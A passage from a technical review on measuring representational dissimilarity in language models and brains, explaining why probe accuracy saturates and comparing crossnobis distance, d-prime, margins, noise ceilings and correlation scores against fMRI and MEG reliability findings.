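The lowest accuracy for any construct after training was 0.902. With shuffled labels, accuracy was 0.50, so the near-perfect scores did not come from the procedure. Wilam compared each construct with its own keyword, not with other constructs, so these accuracies are not entries in a concept matrix. Two constructs usually begin with different words, which should make them even easier to separate.

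Results from natural language are similar. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports that probes identified the language of a text with more than 90% accuracy at every layer after the first, in all six models tested. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes at 37 points early in the training of OLMo-2 1B to distinguish sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from sentences such as "She greeted the woman". Average accuracy reached about 95% by step 4,000 and stayed there for the remaining 32,000 steps, although other measurements showed the representations were still changing.

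### Why a saturated matrix looks high-dimensional

Researchers often turn a dissimilarity matrix into a map with classical multidimensional scaling, which places the concepts as points so that the distances between them match the matrix. The method squares every entry, subtracts the row and column averages, adds back the overall average, and multiplies by −½. Each eigenvalue of the resulting matrix B measures how spread out the points are along one axis of the map. If only a few eigenvalues are large, the concepts vary mainly along a few dimensions.

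Suppose accuracy is saturated, so that all pairs among k concepts have the same value c, with zeros on the diagonal. After squaring, every row average, every column average and the overall average equal c²(k − 1)/k. The entries of B are then

diagonal: c²(k − 1)/(2k)

off the diagonal: −c²/(2k)

This makes B equal to c²/2 times the identity matrix, minus c²/(2k) in every entry. Multiplying B by a list of k numbers that sum to zero gives the same list times c²/2, because the second part contributes zero. There are k − 1 independent lists of this kind. Multiplying B by a list of equal numbers gives zero. B therefore has k − 1 eigenvalues equal to c²/2 and one eigenvalue of zero.

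If every pair of concepts is decoded with the same accuracy, the map of three concepts is an equilateral triangle, the map of four is a regular tetrahedron, and the map of 20 needs 19 dimensions. The participation ratio, a common estimate of dimensionality, is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. For k equally distant concepts, it equals k − 1, the largest possible value. A two-dimensional map of 20 such concepts would show only about 11% (2/19) of the spread, and small random errors in the accuracies would determine which two dimensions it showed.

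This result does not depend on the true arrangement. Suppose a model places 20 emotions on a single line from unpleasant to pleasant, with neighbours 10 standard deviations apart. Every classifier would be essentially perfect, and a map based on the accuracies would have 19 dimensions instead of one. If the model did not distinguish the emotions at all, every accuracy would be about 0.5, and the map would have the same shape at half the size.

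Classes can also really be equidistant in a model's hidden states. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) compares the hidden states of language models with two idealised patterns, one based on meaning and one that puts the maximum distance between any two inputs with different labels. The label pattern was generally strongest near the output, while the meaning-based pattern could remain visible in earlier and middle layers. If the classes are far enough apart, decoding accuracy is close to 1 under either pattern, so distinguishing the two patterns requires a distance measure with no upper limit.

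### Problems below the ceiling

With N test texts, accuracy can change only in steps of 1/N. Choi and Weber had between 101 and 2,212 usable texts per emotion in Gemma 2 9B, so pairs that included the rarest emotion had about 40 test texts and steps of 0.025. With 40 test texts, accuracy can take only five values from 0.9 to 1. Measured accuracy is also noisier on small test sets. For a classifier with a true accuracy of 0.9, it has a standard deviation of 0.047 on 40 texts, or nearly two steps.

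Accuracy also depends on the number of training texts. Take a simple classifier that assigns each text to the nearer of two estimated means, in hidden states with d independent dimensions of variance 1. Errors in the means tilt the direction along which the classifier compares texts. With n training texts per concept, its accuracy is approximately

accuracy ≈ Φ(Δ² / (2√(Δ² + 2d/n)))

The term 2d/n is the noise bias of the plug-in squared distance. The table gives the result for 4,096 dimensions.

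| True distance | 100 texts per concept | 2,000 texts per concept | Unlimited texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.977 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.9987 |

Decoding accuracy makes a pair of concepts 6 apart with 100 texts per concept look closer than a pair 4 apart with 2,000. In the earlier example where grief had fewer texts than the other emotions, plug-in distances made it look like an outlier. Accuracy instead makes grief look unusually close to every other emotion, because it is 0.79 for pairs that include grief and 0.96 for the rest. Training every classifier on the same number of texts would remove this difference.

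In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how accuracy depends on sample size in real hidden states by training probes on subsets of different sizes in 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer. They compared the accuracies with predictions based on the number of examples per dimension. The median rank correlation was 0.86, although they chose the setting that gave the best match in each case. Accuracy also depends on the classifier. On one dataset of true and false statements, logistic regression with a tuned penalty on large weights averaged 84.6% accuracy over the layers of Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 71.2% for the nearest-mean classifier. Accuracies from studies that used different classifiers are therefore not on the same scale.

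Finally, chance performance adds 0.5 to every entry except the diagonal, which is 0, so even two identical concepts are 0.5 apart. Distances of 1 and 2 become accuracies of 0.69 and 0.84, a ratio of 1.2 instead of 2. The constant can also make accuracy look like a proper distance when it isn't one. In a proper distance, going from joy to anger by way of calm can't be shorter than going directly. Accuracies between 0.5 and 1 always meet this condition because any two of them add up to at least 1. Subtracting 0.5 brings the ratio to 1.8. Researchers should keep any negative values that result, as with cross-validated distances.

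### Cover's theorem and held-out texts

Gao and colleagues also checked how often a linear classifier could fit its training texts without error. It did so for 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer, or 90.5%. The true share may be higher, since a classifier that makes errors may not have finished training. The table lists these counts alongside the accuracy of their tuned probe on held-out texts, averaged over layers, with the range across six models.

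| Dataset | Layers with separable training texts | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic headlines | 28 of 28 | 85–94% |
| Sentiment | 26 of 28 | 88–93% |
| Facts about cities | 26 of 28 | 88–97% |
| Hate speech | 26 of 28 | 71–77% |
| Common claims | 24 of 28 | 69–74% |
| CounterFact (true and false statements) | 22 of 28 | 69–85% |

Hate speech and sentiment have the same number of separable layers, but their held-out accuracies differ widely. A theorem Thomas Cover proved in 1965 helps explain why separability is so common. There are eight ways to divide three points in a plane into two groups, and a straight line can produce all of them if the points do not all lie on one line. With four points, a line can produce 14 of the 16 divisions. With six points, it can produce half, 32 of 64, and the share falls quickly after that.

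A flat boundary in d dimensions can produce every division of up to d + 1 points into two groups, and half of the divisions of 2(d + 1) points, provided the points have no special alignment, such as three on one line. Hidden states with 4,096 dimensions therefore allow every division of up to 4,097 texts. If a researcher split 200 stories about joy into two random groups, a linear classifier could learn the split perfectly. Perfect training accuracy in that case gives almost no information about the model.

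Held-out accuracy is a stricter test because the boundary also has to work for texts that were not used to fit it. For the random split of joy stories, it would average 0.5. How strict the test is depends on how the texts are divided into training and test sets. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) cites several findings that probes can score well on control tasks with random labels. In one well-known design, each word gets an arbitrary label, so a probe can succeed on new sentences by recognising words from its training set.

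### Remedies

A researcher can convert accuracy back into a distance with 2Φ⁻¹(accuracy), known in signal detection theory as the discriminability index, or d′. This undoes the compression but cannot break ties, and a perfect score gives an infinite distance. With 200 test texts, one error gives a d′ of 5.2 and two errors give 4.7, so the largest distances are the least precise. The conversion also does not correct for sample size. In the running example, an accuracy of 0.79 becomes 1.6, although the true distance is 4.

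Margins keep more information than accuracy because they measure how far each test text lies from the boundary, not just which side it is on. *Geometry-Lite* (2026), which uses margins to detect unsafe prompts, computes one margin from the distances to the two class means and another from the score of a logistic regression. Wilam found that the probes' median margin rose from 3.2 before training to 13.8 after 4 billion tokens and 16.5 after 84 billion, then fell to 14.8 at the end of training, while accuracy barely changed after the first of these points.

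The size of a margin depends partly on how the researcher trained the probe, because a different penalty on large weights would change every margin. Gao and colleagues explain that when the training texts are separable, logistic regression can always improve its fit by making all the weights larger, so only the penalty keeps them finite.

Calculating the weights with a fixed formula avoids this problem. If the weights are Σ⁻¹(x₁ − y₁), calculated from one half of the texts, the gap between the two concepts' average scores in the other half is the crossnobis distance. This distance has no upper limit, it varies continuously, and its average does not depend on sample size. Dividing it by the spread of the scores gives d′, which does depend on sample size. In the running example, d′ is 1.6 with 100 texts per concept and 3.6 with 2,000, because weights estimated from fewer texts are less accurate,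 which increases the spread.

The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random text about one concept scores higher than a random text about the other. It needs no threshold and changes in finer steps than accuracy, since 20 test texts per concept make 400 pairs. But AUC equals Φ(Δ/√2), where Δ is the distance, so it approaches its maximum of 1 at smaller distances than accuracy does. It is 0.92 at a distance of 2 and 0.998 at a distance of 4. Wilam's probes had a median AUC of 1.000 at every stage after training began.

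Reblitz-Richardson instead adds random noise to the test texts' hidden states and records the noise level needed to bring accuracy below 0.6. If hidden states have a variance of 1 in every direction, this level is about 7.8 for a distance of 4, 11.8 for 6 and 15.8 for 8, so it rises almost in proportion to the distance. The measure distinguished three versions of OLMo-2 1B whose best accuracies were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.75. The average noise level was 5.6 for the version that Reblitz-Richardson had trained further on bare moral statements, such as "Stealing is wrong", compared with 6.9 and 7.4 for two versions trained on ordinary text.

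The main test used only five noise levels, up to 10, and layers that withstood all five also scored 10. All three distances in the example above would therefore have scored 10. Hidden states are also about eight times as large in later layers as in early ones, which makes later layers seem more robust unless the noise is scaled to match.

*Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure* (2026) uses minimum-description-length probing, which accounts for how much data a probe needs to become accurate. Two pairs of concepts can still differ when their probes both reach 100% accuracy, if one probe needed 20 texts and the other needed 200.

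Chun and colleagues use manifold capacity, which needs no trained classifier. It is based on the number of random dimensions needed to separate two sets of hidden states, and it is higher when fewer are enough. They applied it to a model working through logic puzzles one step at a time. Probes could still read each step's answer with more than 90% accuracy during the next two steps, but capacity fell almost to chance level. They suggest that the model still held the answer but no longer in a form ready for use. The chance level depends on the number of texts, since by Cover's theorem 256 texts with random labels need about 128 dimensions. Comparing capacities between pairs of concepts therefore requires equal numbers of texts.

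Reducing the number of dimensions makes the classifier less dependent on sample size but does not remove the ceiling. If a projection onto 50 dimensions kept the whole difference between two concepts 4 apart, accuracy with 100 texts per concept would rise from 0.79 to 0.97, closer to the ceiling. If the projection lost part of the difference, accuracy would fall because of the projection more than the concepts.

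Harder contrasts do not reliably lower accuracy. When Wilam's probes had to separate two uses of the same keyword, such as *for* in a loop and *for* in a list comprehension, the median accuracy was still 0.999. A researcher also cannot choose only hard contrasts when building a dissimilarity matrix, because the matrix needs a value for every pair, including easy ones such as joy and anger. Another option is to train on one kind of text and test on another, as *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* does by holding out some conditions. For example, a probe trained to separate joy from calm in stories about exams could be tested on stories about travel. This measures whether the difference between two emotions stays the same across settings, so a low score can mean either that the emotions are close together or that the difference changes direction.

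## Which measures repeat best: tests on brain recordings

Most direct comparisons of these measures come from brain imaging, where researchers judge a measure mainly by its reliability. They scan a person twice, or split one set of scans in half, then build a dissimilarity matrix from each part and correlate the two matrices. If a measure is sensitive to noise, the matrices differ even though the brain and the stimuli are the same.

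### Accuracy against distances in fMRI

*Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (Walther, Nili and colleagues, 2016) compared decoding accuracy, Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance, and correlation distance on simulated data and four functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) datasets. fMRI tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels, so the pattern for a stimulus has one number per voxel. The distances were substantially more reliable than accuracy. Walther's slides on this work, *Estimating representational dissimilarity measures*, describe the test as a split-half correlation on data with strong and weak signals, using two kinds of linear classifier.

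A scanning session provides few test patterns, so a classifier's accuracy changes in large steps, which partly explained the gap.

The whole set of patterns can also shift from one run (a continuous stretch of scanning) to the next, while the classifier keeps the threshold it learned from the training runs. Suppose two stimuli are 4 standard deviations apart, which allows an accuracy of 0.977. If every test pattern shifts by 1 standard deviation along the direction the classifier uses, almost all the patterns for one stimulus stay on the correct side, but 16% of those for the other cross the threshold. Accuracy falls to 0.92, and a shift of 2 standard deviations lowers it to 0.75. The squared distance stays at 16, because both stimuli shift equally and subtracting one pattern from the other cancels the shift.

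Dividing by the noise covariance, which brain researchers call multivariate noise normalisation, made every measure more reliable. Walther and colleagues preferred the crossnobis distance to both accuracy and correlation distance, partly because cross-validation removes the noise bias. Reliability alone would not justify this preference.

### A second comparison, with MEG

*Multivariate pattern analysis for MEG* (Guggenmos, Sterzer and Cichy, 2018) repeated the test on MEG recordings. Sixteen people looked at pictures of 92 objects in two separate sessions, while 306 sensors recorded their brain activity. Each person saw each picture 20 to 30 times per session. The researchers split these trials into five groups, averaged each group, computed a dissimilarity matrix for every 10 milliseconds, and compared the matrices from the two sessions. They tested four classifiers as well as Euclidean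 and correlation distance, with and without cross-validation.

Two scores measure agreement between the two sessions' matrices. One is their correlation, which ignores differences in overall size, and the other also penalises those differences. The table lists some results for the correlation. The first row omits noise normalisation to show its effect, and all the other rows use it.

| Change in method | Change in correlation between sessions |
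|---|---|
| Adding noise normalisation, averaged over all measures | +0.07 |
| Correlation distance instead of squared Euclidean distance | +0.057 |
| The same, after subtracting the average pattern | −0.007 (not significant) |
| Cross-validating the squared Euclidean distance | −0.005 (not significant) |
| Cross-validating the correlation distance | −0.059 |

Plain correlation distance was the most reliable measure until the researchers subtracted the average pattern over all pictures. All pictures evoke a common response, and correlation distance depends on how strong that response is for each picture. This strength repeats from session to session, so it raises reliability without adding information about how the objects differ. The shared offset in a language model's hidden states could have the same effect.

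Decoding accuracy did worse than the distances on the first score but generally better on the second. Guggenmos and colleagues suggest that this is because accuracy always lies within 0.5 of chance, which limits how large its errors can be. They still advise against raw accuracy for RSA. Weighting each correct or incorrect prediction by its distance from the classifier's boundary recovered most of the lost reliability. With one classifier, the weighted version beat the cross-validated Euclidean distance by 0.025 on the first score, but it lost much of accuracy's advantage on the second.

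The MEG paper recommends the cross-validated Euclidean distance as the default, after noise normalisation. This is very close to the crossnobis distance, so the two papers agree more than their different names for the measures suggest. The MEG paper adds that researchers who need a classifier can weight its predictions, and that those who need correlation distance should apply within-class correction. In its tests, noise normalisation usually mattered more than the choice of measure, and estimating the noise covariance only from the moments before each picture appeared made the dissimilarity matrices less reliable.

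### When noise normalisation makes things worse

Ritchie, Lee Masson and colleagues (2021), in *The unreliable influence of multivariate noise normalization*, questioned whether these gains were general. They reanalysed three fMRI datasets with four measures: correlation distance, classifier accuracy, and cross-validated Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance. They checked whether a participant's matrix repeated and whether it agreed with the average matrix of the other participants. They also correlated it with a reference matrix, which came from human similarity judgements in the first two datasets and from a simple social/non-social division in the third.

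| Dataset | Within a person | Between people | Match with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 striped patterns, early visual cortex, 10 people, 12 runs | Better for all four measures | Better for all but accuracy | Better for correlation and Euclidean distance |
| 54 photographs, object-selective cortex, 14 people, 14 or 16 runs | Better for Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance | Better for all but accuracy | Better for correlation and Euclidean distance |
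| 75 videos of touch, temporoparietal junction, 21 people, 6 runs | Worse overall | Worse for all four | Worse for all four |

The third dataset had the fewest runs, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. When Ritchie and colleagues kept only six runs of the first dataset, normalisation still improved the Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances substantially. Results also varied between brain regions in the same people. In the second dataset, for example, normalisation lowered within-person reliability in a parietal region. *The Unreliable Influence of Noise Normalization on the Reliability of Neural Dissimilarity* (2019), an earlier paper by the same group, found that normalisation did not improve between-person reliability in any of the same three datasets. Details of the analysis can therefore change the result even when the recordings are the same.

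They also object to treating the crossnobis distance and their Mahalanobis distance as one measure. Crossnobis takes its covariance from the part of the scan that a statistical model of the experiment does not explain. Their Mahalanobis distance takes it from the differences between repeated patterns for the same stimulus, which is closer to within-concept variation in a language model. Their distance, without any noise normalisation, did about as well as crossnobis on between-person agreement and on the match with the reference matrices.

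Agreement between people matters because a matrix can repeat well within one person for reasons peculiar to that person. A theory of how people in general represent objects cannot predict a pattern that no one else shares.

### Reliability and validity

A measure can be reliable without being valid, that is, without measuring what it is meant to measure. A matrix of the differences in length between emotion words would be perfectly reliable, because *joy* always has three letters and *sadness* seven, but it would not measure emotion. Caplette and Lippé's clipped correlation distances had the same weakness, since they repeated well because so many were exactly 2. Two groups have therefore looked for a standard other than repetition.

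Bobadilla-Suarez, Ahlheim and colleagues (2019), in *Measures of Neural Similarity*, judged similarity measures by how well they predicted which stimuli a classifier would confuse. They reasoned that if a brain region treats two stimuli as similar, a classifier should confuse the patterns they produce there. They tested 17 measures on two fMRI studies, one of 20 people viewing 16 geometric shapes and the other of 14 people viewing 54 natural images. For each of 12 brain regions, they rank-correlated each measure's similarity matrix with the accuracies of classifiers trained on every pair of stimuli.

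Within each study, the measures ranked almost identically in all 12 regions, with an average correlation between regions of 0.95 in one study and 0.96 in the other, but the average correlation between the two studies was −0.27. The table compares some measures with the usual Pearson correlation, using z statistics. Positive values mean that the measure predicted the classifier's accuracies better than Pearson correlation did, and values beyond about ±3 are significant after correction for the number of tests.

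| Measure | Geometric shapes | Natural images |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 12.1 | −5.2 |
| City-block distance (sum of absolute differences) | 10.5 | −10.4 |
| Cosine | 4.5 | −22.8 |
| Mahalanobis, variances only | 8.8 | −7.6 |
| Mahalanobis, shrunk covariance | not significant | 11.3 |
| Mahalanobis, raw covariance | −3.2 | 10.3 |

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues take this to suggest that the brain's own measure of similarity changes with the task or the stimuli. A simpler possible explanation is that the natural-image study had more data for estimating a covariance matrix, with 16 runs and 54 stimuli against six runs and 16 stimuli in the other study. This may be why the measures that need a covariance matrix did best there.

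Using classifier accuracy as the standard also favours some measures, because accuracy tends to rise with Mahalanobis distance. This bias alone does not determine which measure does best, since the same type of classifier (a linear support vector machine) worked best in both studies but the best measures differed. The researchers also ran a check that needs no classifier. For each of 8,640 triplets of natural images, they tested whether a measure placed an image closer to one of the same shape than to one of a different shape. Measures that better predicted the classifier's accuracies in that study also tended to do better on this test, with a correlation of 0.63 over 14 measures.

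In *Validity of neural distance measures in representational similarity analysis*, Soto, Martin and colleagues simulated brain activity so that they knew the underlying neural responses. They generated responses to realistic faces from a model of how neurons encode face shape, then mixed these responses with random weights, as a scanner mixes the activity of many neurons into one voxel. For each measure, they correlated the matrix from the simulated neurons with the matrix from the simulated scan. Over 100 random mixtures, the inner product (the sum of the products of matching numbers) best preserved the original order of the pairs. Mahalanobis distance with a shrunk covariance, city-block distance and Euclidean distance came next, and the other measures did relatively poorly. More measurement noise lowered the scores, but the number of voxels barely affected them.

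The inner product is a poor choice for comparing concepts, although Soto and colleagues recommend it, because it depends on the lengths of the vectors and on where zero lies. In the earlier example, the inner product of joy (5, 4) and calm (4, 1) is 24, while that of calm with itself is only 17, so calm would count as more similar to joy than to itself. Their test measures how well a matrix repeats across brain recordings, but it doesn't show whether that matrix is the right one to use.

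### A study that ran into the ceiling

Saturation sometimes determines the choice of measure. In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) scanned three adults before an arm amputation and for up to five years afterwards, along with 16 people who had not had one, to test whether the brain's map of the hand survives amputation. Before surgery, the three adults moved their fingers one at a time. Afterwards, they moved the fingers of the phantom hand, which they could still feel.

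The researchers trained classifiers to tell pairs of fingers apart in one session and tested them on another. They described the accuracy as at ceiling, close to 100%, so they added crossnobis distances, which they considered more sensitive to the arrangement of the fingers. Accuracy was lower for classifiers trained before the amputation and tested at the last scan, averaging 90%, 67% and 89% for the three participants. This was still far enough above the 50% expected by chance to show that the phantom hand resembled the original.

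Schone and colleagues needed the distances to test whether the fingers kept their usual arrangement. They rank-correlated the ten distances between the five fingers with the average pattern of people with intact hands. If all ten accuracies had been close to 1, there would have been no order to compare. The researchers also took the two differences in each crossnobis product from different sessions, so only what stayed the same over time counted towards the distance. Six months after surgery, none of the three participants had a less typical arrangement than the comparison group.

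### What carries over to language models

Some of these findings depend on the scanner. A language model's hidden states don't drift between sessions or runs, but the shift that hurt classifiers in the fMRI data can still occur when the training and test texts differ in topic or author. In Hollowell's stories, for instance, a new set of topics could move the hidden states for joy and calm stories in the same direction, leaving a classifier's threshold in the wrong place.

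Soto and colleagues' problem does not arise in language models, because researchers read the hidden states directly, without a scanner that mixes them. The classifier standard from *Measures of Neural Similarity* works poorly for language models, because most pairs of concepts in a trained model would have accuracies near 1, leaving few confusions to predict. The mixed results on noise normalisation are still a reason for caution, because a language model's variation within a concept is not pure noise.

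Researchers can add texts far more cheaply than scans, which removes the coarse steps in accuracy but not the ceiling. A calculation shows how this affects reliability. If the errors in different pairs are unrelated, the expected correlation between two matrices from independent texts is

reliability = variance of the true values / (variance of the true values + variance of the errors)

The table applies this to hidden states with 4,096 independent dimensions of variance 1, for pairs of concepts whose true distances are spread evenly over a range. Accuracy is measured with a nearest-mean classifier trained on half of the texts and tested on the other half, and the "true value" is the average accuracy of such classifiers. The crossnobis distance uses the same two halves and a known covariance matrix.

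| True distances | Texts per concept | Accuracy | Crossnobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 200 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 1 to 3 | 2,000 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 6 to 8 | 200 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| 6 to 8 | 2,000 | 0.64 | above 0.99 |

More texts make both measures reliable when the concepts are close together, but when the concepts are far apart, even ten times as many texts barely make accuracy more reliable. Larger test sets reduce the random error, but better-trained classifiers push every pair's accuracy closer to 1, which shrinks the real differences between pairs by about as much. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results would raise the figures for accuracy somewhat without changing this pattern. The advantage of distances over accuracy therefore holds for language models, but for a different reason than in fMRI, where too few test patterns were a large part of the problem.

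At small distances, more dimensions make crossnobis less precise, because the noise-by-noise term in its error variance grows with their number. That term accounts for nine-tenths of the error variance in the first row of the table. It falls with the square of the sample size, so adding texts reduces it quickly.

### A reliability test for a model

Researchers who study brains have to split scarce data, so each matrix in their test is noisier than the one they publish. With a language model, they can draw a second set of texts as large as the first and rebuild the whole matrix:

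1. Fix the concepts, the layer, the way of pooling tokens and the measure.
2. Collect two equally large sets of texts that share no topics or templates and, if possible, come from different authors.
3. Build a matrix from each set, estimating the average vector for centring and the covariance matrix separately each time.
4. Correlate the two matrices, and compare their average entries as well, because a correlation does not register a change in size.
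5. Repeat the test with smaller and larger sets.

The last step distinguishes two causes of disagreement. If the correlation climbs towards 1 as the sets grow, the disagreement came from having too few texts. If it levels off at 0.8, the two sets differ systematically, for example in their authors' habits, and more texts of the same kind will not remove the disagreement. Hollowell's 1,000 redraws from a single set of stories could detect only the first cause.

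A high correlation could still come from a stable artefact, like the shared response in the MEG data. To check for one, a researcher can build matrices from properties that should not matter, such as the difference in average text length between two concepts, and see how much of the agreement between the two sets remains after controlling for them. Running the test with and without centring, and with and without dividing by the covariance, would show whether either step helps for the model being tested.

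In tests on language models, the equivalent of a second participant is a second model, ideally with the same design and training data but a different random starting point. If a matrix repeats across texts but not across such models, it describes one set of trained weights, much as a matrix that repeats only within one person describes that person's brain.

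## Comparing the model's matrix with the human matrix

A researcher with one dissimilarity matrix for a model and another for people must choose a score for how well they agree. Rank correlation compares only the order of the entries. Pearson correlation also depends on the sizes of the gaps between entries. The cosine between the matrices, computed on their two lists of entries, depends on the entries' sizes relative to zero as well. A Procrustes fit turns each matrix into a map of points, then rotates and rescales one map to lie as close as possible to the other. An error in the distances can change some of these scores but not others.

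### Which errors each score hides

The table shows how well several versions of the four-emotion example match the same human ratings. The model's true squared distances are 10 for joy–calm, 26 for joy–anger, 25 for joy–sadness, 32 for calm–anger, 9 for calm–sadness and 17 for anger–sadness. The accuracies are for the best possible classifier when texts have a variance of 1 in every direction.

| Model's matrix | Rank correlation | Pearson | Cosine |
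|---|---|---|---|
| True squared distances | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Noise bias of 82 on every pair | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Decoding accuracy, exact | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Decoding accuracy, rounded to steps of 1/40 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Bias of 22 on pairs with sadness, 4 on the rest | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Bias of 22 on pairs with joy, 4 on the rest | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Raw cosine distances | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
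| Every pair equally far apart | undefined | undefined | 0.94 |

An equal bias on every pair changes neither the Pearson correlation nor the rank correlation. Exact accuracy doesn't change the rank correlation either, because accuracy always rises with distance, but it compresses the larger distances, which lowers the Pearson correlation.

The cosine is high for almost any matrix. A matrix that places all the emotions equally far apart, and so contains no information about them, still scores 0.94. Diedrichsen and colleagues therefore suggest comparing every cosine-type score with the score of such a matrix.

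A bias that adds the same amount to every squared distance changes the result of a Procrustes fit, even though it leaves the rank order of the pairs unchanged. Adding a constant c to every squared distance adds c/2 to the map's squared spread along each axis. Suppose the true map has squared spreads of 18 and 2 along its two axes, which makes it three times as long as it is wide. A bias of 82 raises these to 59 and 43, and the map becomes only 1.2 times as long as it is wide. After the best rotation and rescaling, 14% of the true map's squared spread remains unexplained. Choi and Weber's comparison of emotions with human norms uses a fit of this kind.

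Changing the score cannot correct an error that changes the order of the pairs. In the example, having few texts about sadness lowers the rank correlation from 0.60 to 0.49, and having few texts about joy raises it to 0.71. The raw cosine distances give 0.03 because the position of zero has reordered the pairs, and undoing this requires the vectors, which the matrix does not contain. These errors have to be corrected in the first step, with a method such as cross-validation or centring.

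Saturation is harder to notice because it can improve the score. People rated joy–sadness as the most different pair, then joy–anger, then calm–anger. The model ranks these pairs in the reverse order, but with 40 test texts all three accuracies round to 1, so the reversal disappears and the rank correlation rises to 0.76. Because the standard rank correlations favour matrices with tied entries, Schütt and colleagues recommend averaging the score over all ways of breaking the ties, which gives 0.71 here. This removes the advantage of having ties but cannot recover the lost order.

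Rank and Pearson correlations also miss some real differences. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated two models that grouped the same conditions together but differed in how far apart the groups were relative to the distances within them. Correlations identified the right model only half the time, no better than chance. Distinguishing the models required cross-validated distances, which have a meaningful zero, and cosine similarity instead of correlation. Supporting a claim that a language model separates pleasant from unpleasant emotions twice as sharply as people do would require both, along with human data that have a meaningful zero.

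A single score can also mix good agreement about distant concepts with poor agreement about close ones. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models with each other using correlation distances between sentences. The rank correlation between two models' matrices averaged about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences. It fell to about 0.31 when they counted only pairs in which one sentence was among the other's nearest 20%, and to about 0.10 for the nearest 0.5%. Part of this drop may come from the narrower range of distances, which lowers most correlations. Comparisons with people have the same problem. A high score over 171 emotions may mostly reflect the split between pleasant and unpleasant ones, even if the model doesn't distinguish guilt from shame as people do.

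### One gap under three scores

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) show how much the choice of score can change the size of an effect. They gave 21 language models two tasks that psychologists had already given to people. In the generation task, a model listed four properties that came to mind for an abstract noun, and a second language model sorted these into categories such as sensorimotor, internal state and social. In the rating task, a model scored nouns from 1 to 7 on dimensions such as colour and emotion. The study uses the models' answers instead of their hidden states, but the comparison with people works the same way.

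The table gives averages over the 21 models for the 93 words and three categories that the two tasks share. Pearson and Spearman (rank) correlations compare the words' scores in each category directly, and RSA compares matrices of distances between the words.

| Score | Rating | Generation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.578 | 0.308 | 1.9 |
| Spearman | 0.506 | 0.321 | 1.6 |
| RSA | 0.491 | 0.104 | 4.7 |

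The models resembled people more in the rating task under all three scores. When each task used its full set of words, the confidence intervals for the two tasks did not overlap under any score. But the rating task's result was less than twice the other task's under one score and nearly five times as high under another. The order of the scores also depended on the words used. For ratings, RSA gave the lowest result on the 93 shared words and the highest, 0.675, on the full 751.

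Much of the difference between RSA and the other scores comes from how they are calculated. Suppose a model's values and people's values have a correlation of r on each of several independent, normally distributed dimensions. The differences between pairs of words on each dimension then also have a correlation of r, and the squared differences have a correlation of r². A Pearson correlation of 0.308 becomes about 0.09 in a matrix of squared distances, close to the 0.104 in the table. For ratings, 0.578 becomes 0.33, well below 0.491, so the rule is only a rough guide. An RSA score of 0.1 and a Pearson correlation of 0.3 can describe the same amount of agreement, so readers who compare the two across studies may wrongly conclude that one study found more agreement than the other.

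### How high a score could be

People disagree with each other, so even a perfect model could not match all of them. The noise ceiling is the score a perfect model would get. Schütt and colleagues estimate upper and lower bounds for it.

To find the upper bound, a researcher converts each person's matrix to ranks (for a rank correlation) or standardises it (for a Pearson correlation), then averages the matrices. The upper bound is the mean correlation between this average and each person's matrix. No matrix can have a higher mean correlation with these people's matrices, but the bound is too high because the average includes each person's own data. The lower bound is the mean correlation between each person's matrix and the average of the others' matrices. It is too low because the average of a limited group is noisy.

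If the matrices of any two people have a correlation of 0.4, a perfect model would have a correlation of √0.4, or 0.63, with each person. With 10 people, the lower and upper bounds on this ceiling are 0.59 and 0.68. With 100 people, both are within 0.01 of 0.63. Adding people narrows the gap between the bounds but does not raise the ceiling, because people still disagree just as much.

The ceiling is much higher if a researcher compares the model with the average matrix of a group. In the same example, a perfect model has a correlation of 0.93 with the average matrix of 10 people. A score of 0.5 is therefore 79% of the ceiling for individuals and 54% of the ceiling for the group.

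The ceiling also depends on the words. When Chlapanis and colleagues restricted the rating task to the 378 most abstract of the 751 words, the models' average correlation with people fell from 0.631 to 0.543. The ceiling fell too, from 0.871 to 0.751, and the models reached 72% of it in both cases, so the lower correlation doesn't show a specific weakness with abstract words. Abstract words cover a narrower range of ratings, which lowers agreement between people by about the same proportion as agreement between models and people.

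Their ceiling is the correlation expected between two groups of people. A model with no noise could reach the square root of that value, because only the human side of the comparison would be noisy. On the 93 shared words, using the square root raises the ceiling for ratings from 0.738 to 0.86 and lowers the models' share of it from 78% to 67%. The ceiling for generation was already 0.966, so the models' share stays at 31–32%. The gap between the tasks shrinks a little but remains large.

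### Entries with shared errors

The usual scores treat the entries of a matrix as separate measurements, even though entries that share a concept share its error. If all the means have equal, independent errors, the errors in the joy–calm and joy–anger differences have a correlation of 0.5, because half of each difference's error variance comes from joy. When the true distances are zero, squaring the differences squares this correlation, which gives the 0.25 mentioned earlier.

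Because these small correlations add up, an error that raises or lowers all the distances together has K times the variance of most other patterns of error, where K is the number of concepts. With 171 emotions, the average of the matrix is far noisier than, for example, the difference between the distances for two particular pairs. An ordinary correlation or cosine gives every pattern the same weight.

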